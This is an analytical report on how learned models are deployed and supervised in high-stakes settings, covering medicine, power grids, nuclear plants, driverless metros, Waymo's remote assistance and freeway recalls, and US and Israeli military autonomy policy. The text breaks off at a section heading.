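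*Real‐world implementation patterns and perceptions of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* reports that 85% of 80 respondents used AI, a figure it says probably reflects recruitment at professional meetings and through mailing lists. Usage logs avoid this problem. Antonopoulos, writing for the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of nearly 400,000 scans that AI had processed in a network of 20 centres, where 91% of radiologists had used the tools. Such logs show that a tool ran, but not whether anyone changed a diagnosis because of it.

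### Why clinicians accept or refuse a model

Doctors' stated reasons are mostly practical. In the survey by Nenow and colleagues, 71.5% of those answering named cost as a barrier, 63.3% named lack of trust and 62% named the difficulty of fitting the software into existing systems. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which drew on 1,692 US physicians, 88% said that proof of safety and effectiveness would help adoption, and 88% were at least mildly concerned about losing skills. Despite these concerns, more than 80% already used AI at work, most often for documentation and summaries.

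*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* covers 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with a tool for detecting brain bleeds. While 50.8% trusted the tool's output when it matched their own reading, only 3.1% did when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

The radiologists were reporting an attitude, and their behavior may differ. A doctor who says "I would not trust it over my own eyes" may still look again after a flag, which would be sensible, or accept the flag against their own judgment at the end of a long shift. If the radiologists did act as they answered, they would be nearly immune to automation bias, but the tool would have little to offer them, since a second reader is most useful when it notices something the first one missed.

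Experience and confidence are also hard to separate. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 22 of 57 clinicians, most of them in intensive care, had used AI in their work. Of those 22, 77% were confident or moderately confident in its recommendations. Using a tool may build confidence, but clinicians who distrust it may also avoid it, which would leave them out of the 22.

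### Power grids: from a forecast to a dispatch order

Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, notes that energy systems have used AI for decades. Forecasting is a natural use because past weather and demand provide plenty of training data, and operators can check each forecast the next day. Utilities also use models to estimate storm damage before sending out repair crews and to sort photographs from power line inspections.

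Control-room uses are harder to confirm. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, says learned systems "can assist" operators with real-time recommendations, but that wording doesn't establish current use. The *Consolidated Artificial Intelligence Inventory* of the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs both reactors and a grid, lists current and planned uses together, so an entry alone does not prove that a system is running. Vendors are less cautious. GE Vernova, which sells grid software, calls AI "the way of the future for grids" in *AI Enters the Power Grid Control Room*.

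A simplified, hypothetical case shows what happens to a forecast once a model has produced it.

1. On Monday afternoon, learned models predict that at 7 p.m. on Tuesday demand will be 60,000 megawatts (MW), wind farms will supply 12,000 and solar panels 1,000. Other power stations must therefore supply 60,000 − 12,000 − 1,000 = 47,000 MW.
2. A forecaster compares several models and may choose another one or adjust the figure, for example because a cold front is arriving early.
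3. The operator adds a reserve, here 3,000 MW, under rules set in advance. Optimisation software then selects the cheapest set of power stations that can provide 50,000 MW without overloading any line, even if the largest generator or any single line fails.
4. Control-room staff review the plan and can order another power station to start.
5. On Tuesday evening, dispatch software recalculates each station's output every five minutes from current measurements and short-term forecasts. Between these runs, automatic controls correct small imbalances every few seconds.
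6. If a tree falls on a line, a protective relay disconnects it within a fraction of a second. The relay compares measured current and voltage with fixed settings and uses no forecast.

The learned model is advisory here, although its output goes largely to other software. The reserve covers the gap if wind supplies 2,000 MW less than predicted, and customers notice nothing. If the shortfall is 4,000 MW, staff must find more power or cut off some customers.

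Setting the size of the reserve requires a judgment about the model. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. A shortfall of more than 3,000 MW would then occur in about 0.13% of hours, or roughly 12 hours a year. Real errors fit a bell curve less well, because extreme weather can raise demand and shut down power stations at the same time.

Texas experienced this in February 2021. Kroposki reports that seasonal planning put the extreme winter peak at 67,000 MW, while the actual peak was 69,000 MW. The cold also disabled many power stations. Operators ordered blackouts to keep the rest of the grid running, while its frequency stayed dangerously low for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, relays would have begun disconnecting more generators to protect them, and the whole grid could have collapsed. The planning figure didn't come from a learned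 model, but a model trained on milder winters would have had the same shortage of examples. The grid survived because staff had the authority to cut off customers and a few minutes in which to do it.

Learned models may move further into grid control rooms. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, ran a working group on learned models in grid operation from 2022 to 2024, which listed data overload and growing mental workload among operators' problems. Even ordinary weather can set off a flood of alarms. A model that filtered them would be doing triage, even if people still operated every switch.

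### Nuclear plants: inside and outside the control loop

Nuclear operators use learned models mainly for work that does not directly change the state of the reactor. Bye (2026) explains why in *AI and Operational Boundaries*. He works at the Halden project in Norway, an international research programme on people and technology in nuclear plants. Bye defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the plant in real time, including the human operators, and asks whether each proposed use falls inside it.

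| Place in the plant | Example | Bye's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Process automation | A learned controller keeps the level in a tank | Possible if engineers confine its inputs and outputs and backup systems limit the harm from a failure |
| Safety loop | Emergency shutdown | Does not seem ready for AI |
| Control room | A model filters alarms or suggests a diagnosis | Open questions about errors and misplaced trust |
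| Maintenance | A model looks for signs of wear in equipment | Already in use, with more time for people to check |
| Document search | A language model finds and groups past event reports | Already in use, with few regulatory concerns while it stays offline |

Engineers in the chemical industry trained a learned controller for the tank because a conventional one could not do the job. Bye reports that it worked perfectly. To use a learned controller in a nuclear plant, engineers would have to answer the industry's standard risk questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Testing helps answer the first two when the controller has few inputs and outputs. To deal with the consequences, engineers rely on a separate safety system, as other process industries do.

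Bye suggests that learned models other than language models can to some extent count as deterministic software, because engineers can verify that the same input gives the same output. I think this is too generous, since a repeatable answer can still be wrong. He is more convincing on language models. An AI engineer may be pleased with 94% correct answers, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. If both figures referred to the same kind of event, the language model's 6% error rate would be about 60,000 times too high.

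Bye notes that the nuclear industry has been sceptical of both AI and ordinary digital equipment in safety systems, where it prefers diverse designs, analogue backups and formal proof. Anyone proposing a learned model therefore has to answer the older objections to software as well as those specific to AI.

Adoption is older and easier outside the control loop. In the 1990s the Halden project was already using what engineers would now call machine learning to validate signals and calibrate instruments. Slides from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, list generative AI search for nuclear plant operations at the Californian utility PG&E. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026) describes inspection models that flag and prioritise data, while qualified engineers, inspectors and operators make the decisions. The magazine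 serves the industry and presents these tools as successes. None of these sources gives the number of plants that use such tools.

The boundary can also move without any change to the software. Bye points out that a search tool for engineers becomes part of the control loop if operators start using it for live advice. The effects of maintenance mistakes can also cross the boundary, because a mistake can leave a hidden fault in equipment that operators rely on months later.

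Bye expects oversight to be easier offline because people have time to think. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, doubts that time is enough. Reviewers who find a tool right for months may stop examining the underlying evidence and, when it flags no problems, treat that as proof that nothing is wrong. This is a warning rather than an observed result, since large-scale use in nuclear regulatory review is still limited. Both can be right, because a deadline months away makes careful checking possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it.

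Developers of microreactors, which are small enough to serve a mine or a remote town, want more autonomy because a full control-room crew would cost too much for so little power. The chief engineer of Westinghouse's eVinci microreactor spoke at *Me, Myself, and AI*, a 2026 NRC conference session on remote and autonomous operation. Bye thinks full autonomy might be acceptable for a reactor underground in a remote place or on the moon, where the worst accident would harm few people, but he expects regulators to keep requiring some human oversight of normal industrial plants. A reactor whose physics shuts it down safely when it overheats may need only fairly simple control rules to run without a crew.

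### Driverless metros

Urban railways have gone further than any reactor in removing human operators. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, and by the end of 2012 Paris had converted Line 1, its oldest, to driverless operation. The systems that keep these trains apart use deterministic logic.

Equipment on the track and trains establishes where each train is. The signalling system then gives each train a limit that it must not pass, such as a point safely behind the train in front. A computer on board continually works out whether the train could still stop in time:

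stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate).

A train at 72 km/h (20 metres per second), with a two-second delay and guaranteed braking of 1 metre per second squared, needs 20 × 2 + 400 ÷ 2 = 240 metres to stop. If the limit is any closer, the computer brakes. Engineers can check this rule for every permitted speed and gradient. The train also stops if it loses contact with the signalling system.

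The trains have no drivers, but staff in a control centre watch the line, speak to passengers and send someone when a door jams or a train breaks down. They mostly help on request, which works because a stopped train is usually safe, so a slow response causes delay more often than injury.

The rules can be this simple because the builders removed most of what a driver would have to interpret. Tunnels, fences and often platform doors keep people off the track, and the rails make steering unnecessary. Streets lack these protections, so a driverless car has to tell a child from a shadow. Nobody has managed to write adequate rules for doing that, which is why developers use learned models to recognise what is on the road.

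## Operating data from driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the main civilian case in which learned models operate a dangerous machine with nobody at the controls. US regulators require operators to report crashes, and the largest operator, Alphabet's Waymo, publishes comparisons with human drivers. Waymo gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, by its own count. Much less is public about the people who assist the cars remotely.

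### How a car gets help

Human supervision during a driverless ride is mostly assistance on request. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how it works. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, compared the remote workers at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to dispatchers who give information to human drivers. Details differ between companies, but a typical exchange goes roughly like this:

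1. The car meets a scene that its software cannot settle, such as unusual traffic controls where it is meant to drop off a passenger. It stops, or carries on cautiously.
2. It sends a request to a remote centre, with a view of its surroundings and sometimes a proposed plan.
3. The request goes to a free worker. At Waymo, this must be someone certified for that type of question.
4. The worker answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path, for example two lane changes to get round a blockage.
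5. The car's software checks the advice against what its sensors detect at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited for a cyclist to pass before taking the suggested route.
6. If no answer comes or the connection fails, the car looks for a safe place to stop. If remote advice cannot solve the problem, the company may send someone to the scene.

Waymo's letter adds that its cars often send a request when they could proceed anyway, and that they resolve the "vast majority" of requests before a worker answers.

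Step 6 makes a slow answer tolerable, but the car needs a safe place to stop. Unlike a metro train, a car in the middle lane of a freeway cannot simply stop where it is.

The arrangement's more basic weakness is that a car requests help only when its software detects uncertainty. If a model assigns high confidence to a wrong output, the car sends no request, and Waymo's agents cannot catch the error because they do not monitor cars continuously.

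### Seventy people and three thousand cars

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars. The fleet was then giving over 400,000 rides a week, so the agent time available for each ride was at most about

70 agents × 168 hours ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 minutes.

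The true figure must be lower, because agents spend some of their time waiting and some of them handle collisions and calls from the police. The calculation rules out the popular suspicion that people in an office are secretly driving the cars, but agents could still be helping often. A 20-second exchange could happen several times in every ride without using up 1.8 minutes.

An average also hides surges in requests. A small pool of agents is enough only while cars get into difficulty at different times. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, cars at dark traffic lights sent requests faster than agents could answer them.

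Waymo puts the median one-way signal delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car covers 2.1 metres in the first interval and 3.5 metres in the second. The worker's thinking time adds far more delay. Waymo says an answer to a car's request takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and in five seconds the same car covers 69 metres. Workers cannot prevent a collision by answering these requests, and Waymo says it did not design them for that purpose. The requests suit a car that has already stopped or has time to wait.

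### The Markey inquiry

The table combines the companies' letters with further answers that they gave the senator's staff.

| Company | Where the remote workers are | What they can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Advise | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Advise; approve the car's proposals | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | Advise; approve the car's proposals | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back |
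| Nuro | United States | Advise | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Advise; nudge the car a short distance; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Advise; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | United States | Advise | At worst 333 ms |

Tesla differs from the other companies in letting its workers take direct control of a car once other options have failed, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive. The speed cap limits the worker, whereas a bounded-control design would limit the model. The cap is sensible because, with a delay of 300 milliseconds, a car moving at 10 mph would be about 1.3 metres ahead of where the worker sees it. When Waymo wrote to the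 senator, it had never used its own 2 mph tool outside training.

All seven companies refused to say how often their workers intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The senator's staff argue that frequent intervention would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the public cannot judge those claims without knowing how often it happens.

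Waymo called the number a trade secret and said that raw request counts reveal little about performance, since its cars resolve most requests on their own. May Mobility objected that companies do not measure sessions in a standard way. These are fair objections to ranking companies by their number of requests. A cautious car would look worse than a reckless one, and a company could improve its ranking by making its cars send fewer requests.

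The senator also requested the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's plan, and the objections to that figure are much weaker. A regulator could define it and collect it in confidence. Motional came closest to giving something useful, reporting that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This suggests that its software has improved at one task, but it doesn't show the total number of interactions.

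The senator's staff also criticise Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them on American road rules, retests them every six months and leaves emergencies to a team in the United States. Both sides rely on indirect evidence of how well the agents perform. Waymo already scores its agents on whether their answers are correct, so it could compare the error rate of those in the Philippines with that of the rest, which would be better evidence than a licence or a 100-millisecond difference in delay.

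The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a limit on delay for remote assistance. The companies have a good reply, because a car that drives itself and checks advice before following it can tolerate older information than a car that a person steers remotely.

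That reply depends on how well the check works, and every company said its cars would reject dangerous advice. The senator's counterexample is a Waymo car in Austin that passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. One case doesn't show how often the check fails, but it shows that a car can accept bad advice when the mistake concerns the meaning of a scene, such as whether a bus is loading children, and the road ahead looks physically clear.

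The workers receive little outside scrutiny. In 2025, Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against a best practice written by an industry consortium. TÜV SÜD reviewed training and daily operations, and confirmed that the agents assist and do not drive. Waymo gave no measured rate of bad advice in its letter. Working conditions vary between companies. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

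### The crash record

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) reports the company's comparison with human drivers, in which its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians.

Any comparison of Waymo with human drivers depends as much on the human benchmark as on the count of Waymo's crashes. In their published method, Waymo's researchers take the number of police-reported crashes of ordinary passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates and divide it by an estimate of the miles those vehicles drove. They make two main corrections. They raise the human count, because people don't report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo has to report its own. They also give more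 weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because a mile in a crowded city centre is riskier than one in a quiet suburb. The Waymo count includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

If the corrected human rate is 4 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 1,080 such crashes in 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave Waymo with about 194. If the researchers overcorrected and the true human rate is only 3, the expected number falls to 810 and the reduction to 76%. To eliminate the advantage, the human rate would have to be less than a fifth of the estimate. Different corrections could therefore change the size of the reduction but could not plausibly reverse it, at least for injury crashes. Deaths are so rare that even 270 million miles of data support much weaker conclusions about them.

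"Human drivers" here means everyone driving on those roads, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, many of them in old cars. Beating that average is a real gain for public health, but it doesn't show that driverless cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a different objection with Sataua: Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so part of the record comes from versions no longer in use. He is right in principle. A software release can remove one fault and introduce another, and miles driven before the release can't rule out the new fault. The miles are fairly recent, though. In February 2026 Waymo was citing results from its first 127 million miles, so more than half of the 270 million came after that count.

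Waymo reported 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than its human benchmark over the first 127 million miles and 95% fewer over all 270 million. If the benchmark stayed the same, Waymo had as many of these crashes as human drivers would have in 12.7 million miles for the first period and 13.5 million for the whole. Nearly all of its serious crashes would then have come in the first period, and its rate over the newer 143 million miles would be less than 1% of the human rate. The cars may have improved that much, but rounding and a changing mix of cities and roads could account for some of the difference, so the rise from 90% to 95% is not a reliable measure of progress.

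The record is also a result of the whole operation. Reimer told Sataua that there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes". Remote workers, mechanics and the managers who decide where cars may go all contributed to the 82%, and outsiders cannot work out how much without intervention rates. The figures are good evidence that a learned model with this support can drive more safely than ordinary traffic, but poor evidence of how safely the same model would drive with fewer people supporting it.

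### Closed lanes

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, states that Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix in six separate events on two days in April 2026. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

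According to the filing, the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. In the first case, assistance on request would probably not have helped, because software that doesn't recognise a closure has nothing to trigger a request about it. The filing does not record whether any of the cars sent a request.

Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The recall was a formal safety notice, and Waymo made the repair by updating the software on its own fleet. The new software detected construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made remote workers better able to help a car already in a zone. It began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and passenger rides returned gradually from late July.

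The fix did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo had updated its software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars then entered lanes that workers had marked off with cones. Another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

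On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the DMV as citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers were present. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips across the country, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It continued some freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, in effect returning from assistance on request to supervision with veto.

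On 19 November Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. It had no repair for the closed-lane problem then or on 30 November, so the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo had responded similarly in May, when it restricted where its cars could drive after NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 vehicles that might enter standing water. Engineers who cannot yet correct a learned model can still shrink its operational design domain.

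A second recall filed the same day concerned police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that led to it, in which a car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the fleet for that fault on 6 November.

### A low crash rate and an imminent hazard

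Waymo's statistics and the DMV's finding can both be sound. The statistics cover past harm, averaged over every mile up to June, whereas the DMV had to judge what might happen next in one particular setting, with the software Waymo was running in November.

None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they add nothing to the crash rate. They are still informative. Nobody knows how often such an entry would kill a worker, but suppose the chance is one in 50. The probability of getting through 11 entries without a death is then

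(49/50)¹¹ ≈ 0.80,

so a clean record is just what one would expect. Yet 11 entries in 40 days is a rate of about 100 a year, which at one in 50 means two dead workers a year. At the fleet's February mileage, that is about one death per 100 million miles, close to the American average for all traffic. A single fault could thus use up most of the safety advantage on deaths while the published crash rate still looked excellent. With a chance of one in 5,000, the same 11 entries would matter very little. The DMV had no way to measure the chance, and waiting for enough deaths to estimate it would have been indefensible.

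The incidents were also related. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the mistake is usually their own, and the next driver may well get it right. Waymo's cars run common software, so if one misreads a closure, the next is likely to do the same, as happened with seven cars on a single day in May. Common software also makes a good repair unusually valuable, since an update can reach the whole fleet within weeks. By November, though, Waymo had tried at least two repairs and the cars were still entering closed lanes. KQED reports that the DMV cited the earlier restrictions and corrective actions in explaining its order. The DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that a correction works.

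The lower crash rate mostly benefits passengers, pedestrians and other drivers on ordinary streets, but a driverless car that enters a closed lane endangers road crews, who rely on cones and signs for protection. A lower average crash rate for everyone else does not make these workers safer.

There is a reasonable case against the ban. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on freeways too, some passengers will now make the same trips with a more dangerous driver. The added risk is probably modest, because Waymo can still carry many of them on surface streets. Estimating it would require a crash rate for freeways alone, and the 82% figure does not separate freeways from surface streets.

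## The public record in defence

Armed forces publish rules, speeches and budgets, but none publishes a record for its weapons comparable to Waymo's crash record. Outsiders can read what the US military requires of an autonomous weapon, and can often learn from the maker what it can do. They depend on leaks, wreckage and interviews to find out how soldiers use it in combat or how often it hits the wrong target, and the people interviewed often have a stake in the answer.

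### What the US directive requires

The central American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. This definition applies whether or not the weapon learned its behaviour from data.

The main requirement is that the design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US policy does not require a person to approve each shot, as War on the Rocks, a military affairs magazine, points out, though officials and commentators often read it that way. The wording is deliberately vague. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level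 of judgment changes with the setting. American allies use similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

Other parts of the directive are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. Operators must get clear feedback on the weapon's status and a clear procedure for switching it off. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts, since the directive lists jamming and decoys among the causes of failure. Unlike the FAA's guidance for aircraft, the directive sets no failure rate. It calls for "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks and states that meeting this standard does not mean avoiding risk by never firing.

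Most new autonomous weapons also need a special review. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves incorrectly. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review, so retraining a model could trigger one. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

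Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, and that aim at equipment and not at people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by aiming at equipment;
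- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles has no condition about speed or numbers, so it also covers slow attacks. The exemptions do not require the equipment under attack to be empty, so it could be an aircraft with a crew inside.

### Choosing a mission and choosing a target

The directive's definition of a "specific target group" determines how specifically a person must choose targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. The table applies the directive's definitions to some typical cases.

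| Case | What a person chooses | What the machine chooses | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pilot locks a drone onto one vehicle | That vehicle | The path over the last stretch | Semi-autonomous |
| A crew fires a homing missile at a particular tank formation | The formation | Which tank to hit | Semi-autonomous |
| A ship's crew sets a defensive gun to automatic | When the gun is on | Each incoming missile | Supervised autonomous |
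| A unit sends a radar-hunting drone over an area | The area, the time and the type of target | Each radar | Autonomous |

The first row is the only one in which a person picks the object that gets hit. In the others, a person chooses a mission and its limits, which can count as "appropriate" human judgment under the directive.

Just Security shows how a mission can loosen after launch. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks. If the tanks can cover 30 km/h, each could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the scouts saw it, an area of about

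π × 10² ≈ 314 square kilometres.

The commander approved an attack on one formation, but the swarm would search an area the size of a large city for anything that looks like a tank. A tight limit on time and area would prevent this, though some drones would then return or crash without hitting anything.

### How much outsiders can check

The text of the directive is public, but its results mostly are not. According to Breaking Defense, a trade publication, the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. It stopped answering the question after the directive was revised in 2023, according to DefenseScoop, which asked for several months (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive doesn't bind the CIA,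 which has used armed drones.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), provides better evidence because it can demand documents. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports its October findings. The office in charge of responsible AI had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's own plan were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The projects examined included software for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that officials told the auditors that projects do not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely. The audit shows that a written commitment is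 poor evidence of what a programme office does, but it doesn't measure whether any weapon is unsafe.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year. The department does not appear to have published a new version since January 2023. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the rules may now be secret.

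The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would write requirements for human judgment into law. Another June bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require operators to keep a means of deactivating a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. A Senate committee has since approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite or waive on its own.

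The Pentagon's 2026 budget request was the first to give autonomy its own line, $13.4 billion, most of it for aircraft. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new four-star headquarters to take over the military's scattered drone programmes, with a first working capability by October 2027. These sources show that the department wants many more uncrewed systems, but they contain almost no information about how closely people will supervise them, because the same aircraft can be remotely piloted or autonomous depending on its software settings.

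### Models that find and sort targets

Much of the military's use of learned models is for advice or triage before anyone fires. The best-known American example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one Army corps identified tanks correctly about 84% of the time, while Maven did so roughly 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow. Models have improved a great deal since, but public figures of this kind are so rare that people still cite the old ones.

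The most serious allegations about this role concern Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. They described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. By their account, the army checked a sample, found the system right about 90% of the time, and let officers treat its output almost as an order. One officer, who called himself "a stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and by these accounts the main check was that the target was a man.

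Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five weeks for one officer. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. Checking that each target is male would remove the women among them but almost none of the men.

The army denied the central claim. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack complies with international law.

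The two accounts conflict about what the software did. They conflict less than they seem to about human review, because the army described what its analysts have to do, while the officers described what they did under pressure. Six people gave consistent accounts, which is substantial evidence, but they were anonymous and no outsider has examined the system. The army's approval logs could settle most of the dispute by showing how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a name. A rejection rate near zero on a list where 10% of the names were wrong would mean that the review was a formality.

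If an American unit worked from such a list, Directive 3000.09 would probably not apply, since a list is not a weapon and a pilot might still drop the bomb. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software chain leading to a strike should count as a weapon system. This argument has merit because once a commander has accepted a wrong name, even a careful pilot has little chance of noticing the mistake.

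### Guns and missiles that fire by themselves

The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since about 1980, has an automatic mode in which it can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire without an order. It follows rules about speed and course and needs no learned model. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode and can hold fire, so this is supervision with veto.

The crew may have only seconds to use that veto. Suppose a ship's radar first sees a sea-skimming missile at 20 kilometres. The missile arrives in 67 seconds at 300 metres per second, or in 22 seconds at 900 metres per second. A gun that reaches 1.5 kilometres has the faster missile in range for less than two seconds, so any useful human decision must come before then. If ten missiles arrive within 30 seconds, a crew approving each shot would have three seconds per missile. This is why the directive exempts such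 weapons from senior review, which is sound reasoning for a ship at sea, where few harmless objects approach at 900 metres per second.

It is weaker where friendly aircraft share the sky. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied jets. Because of cheap drones, these defences are now spreading to bases and cities, where a mistaken shot can also hit someone on the ground. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to shorten the Pentagon's lengthy approval process for counter-drone weapons.

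Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target, use similar automation to attack. Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys them by itself. Its operators choose only the mission, but it attacks a narrow class of targets, and civilians seldom run air-defence radars. Distinguishing military targets from civilian ones is far harder for a weapon that looks for trucks or people.

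Claims that a loitering munition has chosen human targets by itself rest on thin evidence. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking retreating forces without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the weapon was fully autonomous, which the maker disputes. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can find and attack targets with no operator involved. Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but it also has wreckage to examine. Investigators can establish from a captured drone that its camera and processor are good enough to select a target, but it is much harder to prove that the drone did so on a given day.

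The same uncertainty applies to Western products. Just Security describes the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, as able to carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. If so, the Altius requires approval before action, but a change of settings or orders could make it an autonomous weapon without any visible difference.

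### Drones that finish the flight alone

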